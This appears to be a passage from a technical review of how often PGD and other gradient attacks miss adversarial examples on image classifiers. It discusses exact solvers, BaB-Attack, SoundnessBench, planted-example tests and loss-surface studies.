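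### The gap between PGD error and verified error

The same paper compares PGD, again with 200 steps and 10 restarts, with an exact solver on full test sets. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, Gowal and colleagues tried a faster relaxation, and if that couldn't prove the image robust, they counted it as vulnerable. The "verified error" is therefore an upper bound on the true error, and the gap between it and the PGD error is an upper bound on the share of images where PGD missed an existing attack.

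For an IBP-trained MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.1, the error was 2.11% under PGD, and the verified upper bound was 2.23%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 12 of the 10,000 images. The network misclassified 1.06% of images without an attack, so at most 117 correctly classified images were vulnerable, and PGD missed at most about 10% of those.

On another IBP network, trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD missed at most 58 images at a budget of 0.2 (21% of the vulnerable images), 193 at 0.3 (30%) and 454 at 0.4 (34%). The weights are the same at all three budgets, unlike in the table from Tjeng and colleagues, but the figures don't prove that misses increase with the budget, because timeouts may also increase. On one small certification-trained network, for example, the solver timed out on 3 images at 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3.

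The limits on how many images PGD could have missed are looser on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 2/255, one IBP network had a PGD error of 45.09% and a verified error of 49.98%, so PGD may have missed up to 489 images. At 8/255, another IBP network had a PGD error of 65.23% and a verified error of 67.96%, so PGD may have missed up to 273.

The paper also includes networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, but it reports no verified errors for them because the solver could not produce a useful bound in the time available. The comparison therefore omits the networks that matter most for judging PGD against adversarial training.

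### BaB-Attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues later combined gradient attacks with the solver's search over on-off patterns in BaB-Attack, described in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). BaB-Attack looks for adversarial examples, but in practice it stops before searching every pattern, so one may still exist when it finds none.

The paper tests it only on "hard instances", which are images that survived strong attacks and that a verifier called α,β-CROWN failed to prove robust. The attacks were two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks.

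BaB-Attack works on a hard instance as follows:

1. PGD with varied starting points collects near misses, which are images that the network still classifies correctly but with a margin close to zero. The attack records which ReLUs are on and which are off for each near miss.
2. A search from the top takes eight ReLUs and creates a branch for each of their 2⁸ = 256 on-off combinations. The verifier computes an upper bound B on the margin in every branch and discards those where B is negative.
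3. The attack selects some of the remaining branches at random, with probability proportional to e^(0.1B), so a branch with a higher possible margin is more likely to survive. It then splits these branches by another eight ReLUs, and so on.
4. A mixed-integer solver searches the most promising branches before the splitting is complete. To make its task smaller, the attack also fixes every ReLU that has the same state in all the near misses.
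5. A second search runs at the same time from the bottom. It starts from one near miss, fixes most ReLUs in their current state and frees those on which the near misses disagree. The solver looks for the highest margin under these conditions, and its solution joins the collection of near misses.

The attack could run for up to an hour per image. The table shows results for five networks that the paper describes as adversarially trained, although one CIFAR-10 network was also trained with a certification loss. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

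| Network | Successes of the earlier attacks | Hard instances | Successes of BaB-Attack | Share of vulnerable images that the earlier attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
| B (MNIST) | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 1.4–21% |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 0.2–8% |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 0.1–14% |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 0.3–31% |

In the last column, the lower figure counts only the adversarial examples that BaB-Attack found. The higher one assumes that every hard instance has one. (The main text also describes a sixth network as adversarially trained, but the appendix says that its training was ordinary. BaB-Attack succeeded on 26 of its 1,207 hard instances.)

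BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 62 of the 1,993 hard instances in the table, about 3%. So hundreds of restarts and a combination of other attacks can still miss them on adversarially trained networks. The remaining 97% are undecided, and most could be robust images that the verifier was too weak to certify.

The most precise result is for network A, a reduced version of the MNIST architecture that Mądry and colleagues used, with the same budget of 0.3. The strong attacks missed at most 2.9% of its vulnerable images, far below the 12% that PGD missed on the small network of Tjeng and colleagues at a budget of 0.1. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that extra restarts and better attacks can find most of the adversarial examples that PGD misses on a small network.

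More gradient steps would not necessarily have found the rest. Zhang and colleagues restarted PGD from the near misses, but this did not help. They also ran six other attacks on the hard instances. The most successful was Square, which changes random square patches of the image and uses no gradients. It succeeded on 4 of the 47 hard instances for network A and 3 of the 616 for network B.

Tests with parts of BaB-Attack switched off suggest where the missed examples were. On network B, the search from the top alone succeeded on 6 images. Fixing the ReLUs that all the near misses shared raised this to 10, adding the search from the bottom instead raised it to 31, and all the parts together succeeded on 32. Most of the successes on B thus depended on searching around images that gradient attacks had already found. In these cases, PGD seems to have come close to the right on-off pattern and then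 stalled, whereas in the two-pixel example it went to the wrong side of the box. This may not be typical of all misses, because a search around near misses favours adversarial examples with similar patterns.

Even when BaB-Attack found no adversarial example, it usually brought the margin closer to zero than the gradient attacks had. Zhang and colleagues report this for four networks, three of which are in the table. On the images where BaB-Attack got closer, the gradient attacks had not reached the highest margin in the box, though some of those images may well be robust.

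### Smaller perturbations than AutoAttack's

Running an attack with a fixed budget does not show how far its result is from the best possible one. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) measured this distance with a solver that starts from the relaxed program and gradually corrects it.

A ReLU with input v should output v when it is on and 0 when it is off, but the relaxed program can give it an output r that equals neither. The method measures this error as the smaller of r − v and r, neither of which can be negative in the relaxed program. The total error over all ReLUs is called the sum of infeasibilities. If it reaches zero while the output is still a misclassification, the solution is a real adversarial example.

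Minimizing the sum directly is hard because each ReLU has two possible errors. The method therefore guesses which error applies to each ReLU, leaving a linear program to solve. It then changes the guess for one random ReLU and solves again. It always accepts a change that lowers the total error and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so it can escape a local minimum where gradient ascent on the image might stay stuck.

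Wu and colleagues took the first 40 correctly classified test images for each of three MNIST networks, 120 cases in all. AutoAttack first found the smallest successful perturbation it could. The solver then looked for a smaller one, lowering the size limit by 2% at a time until it proved that none existed or reached the 30-minute time limit. It improved on AutoAttack in 53.3% of the cases, with a median reduction of 22% and a maximum of 58%.

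Suppose AutoAttack's smallest successful change to an image is 0.050 and the solver finds one of 0.039, a reduction of 22%. At a budget of 0.06, both methods show that the image is vulnerable, but at 0.04, an evaluator relying on AutoAttack would count it as robust. Even a large error in the distance causes a miss only if the budget falls between the two values. This helps explain why AutoAttack can fail to find the smallest change for half of the images here while strong attacks miss only a few percent of vulnerable images on network A. The three networks are fully connected benchmarks from a verification competition, so the result is evidence about ReLU networks in general and may not apply to adversarially trained ones.

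### Network size and floating-point arithmetic

Exact solvers work best on networks unlike the ones people usually attack. Tjeng and colleagues handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, but it had been trained for certification, which leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. They also compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture. The one trained for certification averaged 121 such ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds to solve on average, while the adversarially trained one averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. None of these papers gives an exact count of PGD's misses on a large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget of 8/255.

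PGD's miss rates on certification-trained networks may be lower or higher than its miss rates on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training removes adversarial examples that PGD finds and has no direct effect on those it misses, so misses could become a larger share of what remains. But it may also smooth the loss and make PGD's search easier. Two MNIST networks have complete results at a budget of 0.1. PGD missed 12% of vulnerable images on the adversarially trained one and 11% on the certification-trained one, but their architectures differ, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

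An exact solver's proof of robustness can fail in practice because solvers treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, while computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, note that this difference makes it possible to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier has declared robust. They avoid the rounding problem by verifying networks whose weights and activations take only a few whole-number values.

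The order of operations matters too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, it equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it subtracts first. They built networks that detect such differences and behave maliciously only on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to give correct limits on the outputs.

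A network from ordinary adversarial training has no such trigger. Rounding would probably matter only for images where the highest margin in the box is almost exactly zero. It could affect the maximum number of misses, which assumes that every image the solver declared robust really is. The minimum doesn't depend on the solver's proofs, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running it through the deployed network.

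## Tests with adversarial examples planted in advance

An exact solver has to search the whole box to count PGD's misses, which limits it to small networks. Planting an adversarial example avoids that search. If an evaluator builds a network of any size that misclassifies a known point in the box, an attack that finds no adversarial example in the box has missed at least one. The drawback is that this network does not come from ordinary training.

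### How SoundnessBench hides adversarial examples

Networks with planted adversarial examples can help developers find bugs in verifiers (programs that try to prove robustness). If a verifier reports a proof for an input with a known adversarial example, the proof is wrong. But verifiers often run PGD before they attempt a proof, and if PGD finds the example, the proof code never runs on that input. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to plant adversarial examples that PGD misses.

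Zhou et al. train each network on 20 synthetic inputs. Each input has 10 to 75 random coordinates between −1 and 1 and a random label of 0 or 1. The perturbation budget, which limits how far each coordinate can move, is 0.2 or 0.5, so the allowed perturbations form a box around the input. For ten of the inputs, Zhou et al. pick a random point near a corner of this box, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the budget. Training should make the network misclassify this point and leave no other errors that an attack can find.

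The training loss has two terms. If m is the margin at a planted point, the term for the planted points is the average of

$$\max(0,\; \lambda - m), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

(The paper's formula takes the true-class logit at the original input, but this looks like a slip, since its definition of an adversarial example compares both logits at the planted point.)

This term is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, whereas cross-entropy would keep increasing the lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the planted point easier for attacks to find. The reason is probably that logits change continuously. If the wrong class leads by m at the planted point, and the lead can change by at most K per unit of distance, the network also misclassifies every point within m/K of the planted one. A larger m therefore means a wider region of errors or a steeper slope towards it, and capping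 the lead at 0.01 allows the region to be tiny.

The other term is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, using PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest perturbation of each input, but here that made convergence difficult because the two terms conflict. For example, correcting the network at one point might break it at another, and correcting the second might break the first again. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a sliding window of the perturbations from the last 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and train on all of them together.

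### Attacks on the planted examples

SoundnessBench contains 26 networks, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Each network misclassified all ten of its planted points, 260 in total. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every box with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of 5,000-step PGD, or five million gradient steps per input. They kept a planted example only if every attack on its box failed, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples.

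The attacks also failed on all 260 inputs without a planted example. On the two networks with four hidden layers, the verifier NeuralSAT proved 17 of the 20 unplanted inputs robust. On the same networks, the attacks missed an adversarial example for 18 of the 20 planted inputs. The attacks' failure therefore did not show whether an input was robust or had an adversarial example that they had missed.

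Zhou and colleagues report no test with a stronger attack than those used in the filter. The verifiers also searched for adversarial examples, with 100 seconds per input, but missed most of the hidden ones. Judging from the averages in the paper, one version of α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for about 10 of the 206 inputs. "Hidden" therefore means only that particular attacks failed. For these networks, unlike the cryptographic constructions, there is no argument that a better attack must also fail.

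The benchmark exposed bugs. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs for some networks with average pooling, because a library they share handled certain pooling layers incorrectly. An older version of a third verifier, Marabou, returned false proofs for a network with tanh units and for both vision transformers.

### Why PGD missed them

Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified point for two networks. The average was 0.00026 on a convolutional network with a budget of 0.5 and 0.00073 on a vision transformer with a budget of 0.2. If the convolutional network's error region were a cube reaching 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the 25-dimensional box. A random start would almost certainly miss it, so PGD would have to follow a slope in the loss to reach it from outside. Adversarial training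 makes this harder because it lowers the loss wherever PGD finds it high.

The position of the planted points may also matter. PGD's sign-based steps often end exactly at a corner of the box. On the convolutional network, a planted point can be up to 0.01 from the nearest corner, almost forty times the average distance to a correctly classified point. PGD could therefore reach that corner and still fail because the network classifies it correctly. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether smaller steps would help.

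SoundnessBench proves that the attacks missed adversarial examples, but not that they had usable gradients, because it did not measure the gradients. The networks are deterministic and use standard layers, so random or shattered gradients are unlikely. But near the small region around a planted example, a gradient may be accurate only over a distance much shorter than a PGD step, which would count as gradient masking even in the narrow sense.

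### Hiding without special training

Ordinary adversarial training has no sliding window and no loss term that protects an error. Zhou and colleagues measured how much their changes matter by removing them from a network with one convolutional layer. The table shows the number of hidden examples out of ten, averaged over five training runs per setting.

| Training | ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | ε = 0.5, 75 inputs |
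|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (window of 300) | 6.2 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Without the capped margin loss | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Window of 100 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Window of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training with a window of 1 is ordinary adversarial training plus a loss term to preserve the planted examples. Even with that term, none of the 200 examples stayed hidden. This is some evidence that ordinary adversarial training rarely hides adversarial examples this well by accident.

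However, the filter was far stricter than a normal evaluation. A single run of 20 or 100 gradient steps may miss an example that five million steps can find, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many examples were missed this way. Tjeng and colleagues showed with their exact solver that such misses also occur when no examples are planted.

Results on 20 random inputs are also hard to extrapolate to photographs. SoundnessBench attacks the same inputs it used for training, so adversarial training has had 5,000 epochs to remove the errors PGD can reach in those particular boxes. A normal evaluation uses test images the network has never trained on. The benchmark shows that adversarial training can hide an adversarial example while another loss term preserves it. Measuring how often examples stay hidden without that term requires networks with no planted examples.

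### An active test for attacks

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant adversarial examples that a strong enough attack should find. An attack that misses them is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

For each test image, the test builds a new two-class classifier that keeps every layer of the original network except the last. In most of the experiments, it samples 999 random points inside the box and one at a corner, then trains a new last layer to put the corner in one class and the other points, including the original image, in the other. If the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, the corner is an adversarial example by construction. Otherwise, the test skips the image.

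Zimmermann and colleagues make the test harder by shifting the decision boundary until it almost touches the corner point, measured in the last layer's input features. They then run the defence's original attack on the new classifier. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also try random points, because a pass means little if those succeed nearly as often.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed. One of the 11 was thermometer encoding, the defence with shattered gradients that Athalye and colleagues broke. A later attack on it passed. Another was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04. Their evaluation code had a bug that let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug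 and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. A low score can therefore come from masking, a bug or too few steps, and the test doesn't show which.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the class the network had predicted rather than away from the true class, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The test cannot detect this flaw because its new classifiers always classify the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

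An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the later attacks also failed it, although they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. For one of these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks, which left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the test harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, but the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

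None of the 13 defences is a network trained by the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues mention adversarial training only as a defence that had withstood attacks so far, and they give no score for PGD against it. The closest cases are two variants of adversarial training, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. The test for feature scattering was the one that random guessing could pass. Both the original attack and the later one failed for adversarial interpolation.

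Even if an attack scored perfectly on this test with a standard adversarially trained network, it could still miss adversarial examples on the original network. The test is well suited to detecting gradient masking in the earlier layers, because the new classifier is built on those layers and is affected too. But whether a usable gradient leads towards an adversarial example also depends on how the last layer combines the features, and the test replaces that layer. PGD could find the planted corner easily and still climb towards a part of the box with no adversarial example on the original network.

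### Inputs that are robust by construction

The opposite control is an input known to have no adversarial example, so a failed attack is the correct result. SoundnessBench has such inputs only where a verifier can prove them robust. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) repeated SoundnessBench's planting method in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, with 80 planted and 80 unplanted inputs. Their networks compute polynomials, which makes exact algebraic verification possible.

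Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead design networks whose robustness follows from a short proof. One design passes each input coordinate x through

$$t + \max(0,\, \alpha - x) + \max(0,\, x - \beta)$$

This equals the constant t whenever x lies between α and β. If that range covers every input the budget allows, the layer maps the whole box to a single point, and any network placed after it gives the same output throughout the box. PGD would find a gradient of exactly zero and a constant loss. Severe masking can produce the same results on a vulnerable network, so a flat loss alone does not indicate that an attack has missed an adversarial example.

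Another design uses an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation size r at which a given network misclassifies a given input. At a perturbation budget of 0.999r, the input is barely robust. Several verifiers still reported adversarial examples at this budget, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. They also found that a bug caused one verifier to return false proofs of robustness at budgets above r. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

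The annual competition for verifiers has tightened its rules on such borderline cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarial example must now lie exactly within the allowed inputs. An example whose outputs meet the condition for an error only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. The competition still includes SoundnessBench, whose target margin of 0.01 is a hundred times this tolerance.

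Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 robust instances and did not study PGD's misses, but their second design could also be used to test PGD. An evaluator could attack the same input on the same network at budgets of 0.999r and 1.001r. Failure would be correct at the smaller budget and a miss at the larger one. PGD would probably fail at both, because Tjeng and colleagues found that its success rate drops sharply when the smallest successful change is close to the budget.

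## Measurements of the loss surface

Planting an adversarial example changes the network, so we can learn little from planted examples about the loss that PGD tries to maximize on an ordinary adversarially trained network. Several groups have measured that loss directly around test images. Their measurements cover only a tiny part of the box of allowed perturbations around each image, but they indicate whether a gradient stays accurate over the length of a PGD step. If it does, PGD's failure to find an adversarial example is not gradient masking in the narrow sense.

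### Slices, curvature and linearity

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so nobody can plot the whole loss surface around it. A slice plots the loss along two chosen directions. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compute the loss at

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon_1 \delta_1 + \varepsilon_2 \delta_2$$

where δ₁ is the sign of the gradient at the original image and δ₂ is the sign of random noise. They vary ε₁ and ε₂ and plot the loss as a height. If the gradient is a good guide, the surface rises steadily along δ₁. If the loss shoots up close to the image and then falls, the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance.

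Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Along a direction v, it is approximately

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - 2L(x) + L(x - hv)}{h^2}$$

for a small distance h. The result is zero on a straight line and large where the loss bends sharply. The Hessian matrix holds the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions that bend upwards most. The margin of a ReLU network is linear inside each region and bends only at the borders, so a very small h usually gives zero. A distance close to the attack's step size is more informative.

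Another approach compares the network's output with a straight-line prediction. For a function f with gradient g at x, the prediction at x + δ is f(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* applies this to the logit of the predicted class and divides the prediction error by the size of the actual logit. If the prediction is 5 and the logit is 4, this "linearization error" is 0.25. It also measures the cosine similarity between the FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

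If the margin m were exactly linear throughout the box, PGD with enough steps could not miss an adversarial example. The highest margin would be m + ε‖g‖₁, at the corner to which the gradient points. If the margin is never more than γ above the straight-line prediction, its maximum is at most

$$m + \varepsilon \|g\|_1 + \gamma$$

and a negative value proves that the image is robust. But γ has to hold for the whole box, and finding it is a search much like the attacker's own. In the two-pixel example, the margin is exactly linear at every point PGD visits and in three quarters of the box. The largest departure from linearity is 2, and it occurs where b = 1, well inside the region PGD moves away from.

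### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues based their conjecture about PGD on an experiment with a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

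The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the box would be on average. The angle between two runs' perturbations was close to 90°, which is typical of unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height.

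The gradient at the original image did not always point toward these peaks. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against it, and larger perturbations were less aligned with it. PGD can adjust for this because it computes a new gradient at every step.

The clustering does not prove that PGD reached the highest loss in the box. If 100,000 independent runs all miss a higher peak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of starting points lead to it. But because the box has so many dimensions, the set of starting points that lead to a peak can be wide in every direction and still be practically impossible to hit at random. For example, a region that covers 99% of the range of each of 3,072 pixel values fills only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box, though the actual set need not have this shape.

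In the ten-pixel version of the two-pixel example, there is about a 91% chance that 100,000 random restarts all miss the adversarial examples. They would then all end at exactly the same margin, the tightest cluster possible.

Attack runs with similar final losses can also differ in whether they change the network's prediction, because their losses may fall on either side of the value at which the prediction changes. In the public MNIST contest, for example, fifty restarts fooled the network on 290 more digits than a single run. The histograms of final losses cover too few images to show how the losses were distributed on those digits.

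### Four images that PGD missed

Images where PGD is known to have missed an adversarial example can help explain why it misses them. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) attacked a large CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained with 200,000 extra unlabelled images. At a budget of 8/255, PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts left an accuracy of 61.10%. A targeted attack, which runs a separate search towards each wrong class, reduced it to 56.30%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 4.8% of the test images, or more than a tenth of the vulnerable ones.

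Uesato and colleagues chose four images on which PGD had failed and the targeted attack had succeeded. For each image, they plotted a slice of the loss surface, with one axis towards PGD's best perturbation and the other in a random direction. The surfaces were rather smooth, and over much of the box of allowed perturbations, the slope pushed PGD towards one side of the plot and away from another. The handwritten "eight" that an exact solver turned into a "two" had shown a similar pattern, but on a network that had never trained on PGD images.

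Uesato and colleagues rightly call the smoothness weak evidence against gradient masking. One axis of each slice is random, so the slice probably does not contain the adversarial example that the targeted attack found. It shows that the loss is smooth around PGD's path, but not how the loss behaves between that path and the adversarial example. A slice with one axis pointing towards that example would have been more useful.

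The targeted attack's success is better evidence, because that attack also uses gradients. On these four images, following the network's gradients could lead to an adversarial example when the attack increased a different loss. PGD's loss was not an obvious mistake, since PGD maximized the margin, which is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

A further check used SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the loss at random nearby points, without using the network's gradients. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, so SPSA was the slightly weaker attack, though the two usually reached similar margins. If the network's gradients were incorrect, SPSA should have done better, so the result is evidence against masking. It is not evidence against search failure, because SPSA climbs the same surface as PGD, and a slope that leads PGD to the wrong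 part of the box can mislead SPSA too.

Uesato and colleagues also compared the final losses from the 20 restarts. On randomly chosen images, the losses were tightly clustered, and the researchers concluded that PGD had probably found near-optimal perturbations. On two of the images that PGD had missed, the losses varied from run to run. They describe this variation as evidence of gradient masking, but it is not evidence of masking in the narrow sense, because PGD can end at local maxima with different losses even when every gradient is exact.

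Uesato and colleagues report variation on only two of the missed images in that comparison, which suggests that the losses on the rest were clustered. The rest may be more revealing, because if their losses were clustered, all the restarts reached similar losses and still missed the adversarial examples.

### Smooth surfaces and true robustness

A smooth, nearly linear surface can be a sign of true robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares many CIFAR-10 networks, some of which appear in the table below. PGD used 25 steps with a budget of 8/255. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percent, which is consistent with a sample of 200 images.

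| Training method | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | Linearization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Curvature regularization | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled data | 66.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 | 0.09 |
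| Adversarial, geometry-aware | 66.5% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 2.01 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 2.97 |
| Adversarial, with FGSM (collapsed) | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 3.37 |

Curvature regularization penalizes a network during training if its loss bends sharply near the training images. The resulting network kept 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, only two percentage points less than under PGD. The flatter surface accompanied robustness that held up under a stronger attack, which supports the view that PGD often fails on smooth networks because no adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation.

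Linearization errors are several times higher for networks trained with feature scattering and adversarial interpolation than for the PGD-trained network, so the gradient at the original image is probably a poor guide over most of the box. These are the two variants of adversarial training that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested with planted examples. The PGD attack overestimated their accuracy by at least 28.5 and 34.5 points respectively.

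Smaller numbers of misses do not show up in the averages. The network trained with unlabelled data and the geometry-aware one (which gives more weight to training images close to the decision boundary) have the same FGSM–PGD similarity to four decimal places, but PGD overestimated accuracy by at least 2 points on the first and 8 points on the second. If the sample was 200 images, those differences are at least 4 and 16 images. An average over all images can hardly reveal a problem that affects so few, and the study does not report separate measurements for the images that PGD missed.

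PGD can succeed even on a rough surface. The ordinary network has one of the lowest similarities and the highest linearization error in the table, yet PGD succeeded on every image. Adversarial examples are so common around these images that PGD finds one even when the gradient is a poor guide.

### On-off patterns

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switch on or off, so counting switches is another way to study how far a gradient can be trusted. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) did this in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They used an architecture in which one part determines which units are on and another computes the output. Whether a unit is on depends on which side of a flat boundary the image lies, so the distance from an image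 to each boundary is easy to calculate.

After adversarial training, images were typically farther from these boundaries than after ordinary training, and PGD pushed fewer of them across each boundary. In convolutional versions, the attack made the patterns of different classes more alike after both kinds of training, but usually by less after adversarial training. For the digits 0 and 1, the attack raised the overlap between active units from 66.2% to 70.2% with adversarial training, and from 59.7% to 78.1% without it.

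With fewer switches, the network is closer to linear along PGD's path, which fits the low linearization errors above. However, Rao and colleagues only compared the original images with the ones PGD returned, and did not look for adversarial examples that PGD had missed. In the two-pixel example, the only relevant ReLU is off at the original image and stays off throughout the attack. The switch count would be zero, even though PGD misses every adversarial example in the box. Rao and colleagues' fully connected MNIST network was also weak, with 66.4% accuracy on unaltered digits after adversarial training.

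The MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues prepared for their public contest contain units like the one in the two-pixel example. The researchers found that adversarial training had left only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, so it outputs zero until x passes a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the budget is 0.3. A pixel at 0.1 can't reach the threshold, so changing it has no effect through this filter. A pixel at 0.3 can reach it, but the gradient through the filter is exactly zero until it does. If PGD starts from the original image, the filter's gradient therefore gives it no information about the effect of raising the pixel above 0.5. A random start has a one in six chance of putting that pixel above the threshold.

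Mądry and colleagues present the thresholds as a way the network resists small changes, and do not connect them with missed adversarial examples. Still, the thresholds are a plausible explanation for some of the misses in the contest. They also make it harder to distinguish masking from search failure, because the gradient is correct and useful for many pixels but uninformative for others.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a small network on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. Its average error rate over several training runs was 10.86% under 100-step PGD but 19.58% under Square, a random-patch attack that uses no gradients. PGD thus missed adversarial examples for at least 8.7% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, PGD was the stronger attack, with a ResNet-18 showing an error rate of 54.97% under PGD and 50.59% under Square.

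### The surface over weights

Liu and colleagues mainly studied a different surface, the worst-case loss in the box as a function of the weights. They found that adversarial training makes this surface harder to descend during training. This does not contradict the smooth surfaces found over images, because PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

One of their examples has a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), with an original input of x = 1. With a perturbation budget of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 if θ is positive and 0.4 if θ is negative. As θ increases through zero, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to θ therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. This puts a kink in the loss surface over weights at θ = 0, even though the loss is a smooth function of x for any fixed θ.

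For general networks with smooth losses, they prove that the difference between the weight gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ is at most

$$A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon B$$

where A and B limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the image. The term 2εB does not shrink as the two sets of weights come closer together, so the gradient can jump, and a larger budget permits larger jumps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian over weights also grew with the budget, which means that training ended in sharper minima.

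Liu and colleagues also moved the weights slightly in opposite directions along the most sharply curved direction and attacked both versions of the network with PGD. The two resulting perturbations were much less similar than after equal moves in a random direction. This may be because many distant peaks in the box have almost the same height, as the restarts of Mądry and colleagues suggest, so a tiny change to the weights could alter which peak PGD reaches. The experiment doesn't show whether a higher peak exists elsewhere.

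### Adversarially trained networks that mask gradients

Some forms of adversarial training do produce gradient masking. The clearest example is training against FGSM, which takes one large step. Vivek and Babu trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and compared the average losses that FGSM and PGD reached. After 4,000 training iterations, the losses were similar. After 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and slices of the loss surface curved sharply near the images. When they trained the same architecture against PGD, they saw no sharp curvature early or late in training.

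Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM. The networks classified 90.9% and 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 87.4% and 90.3% of unaltered images, but both classified 0.0% of PGD images correctly. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a restricted set of images that a network can learn to recognize them.

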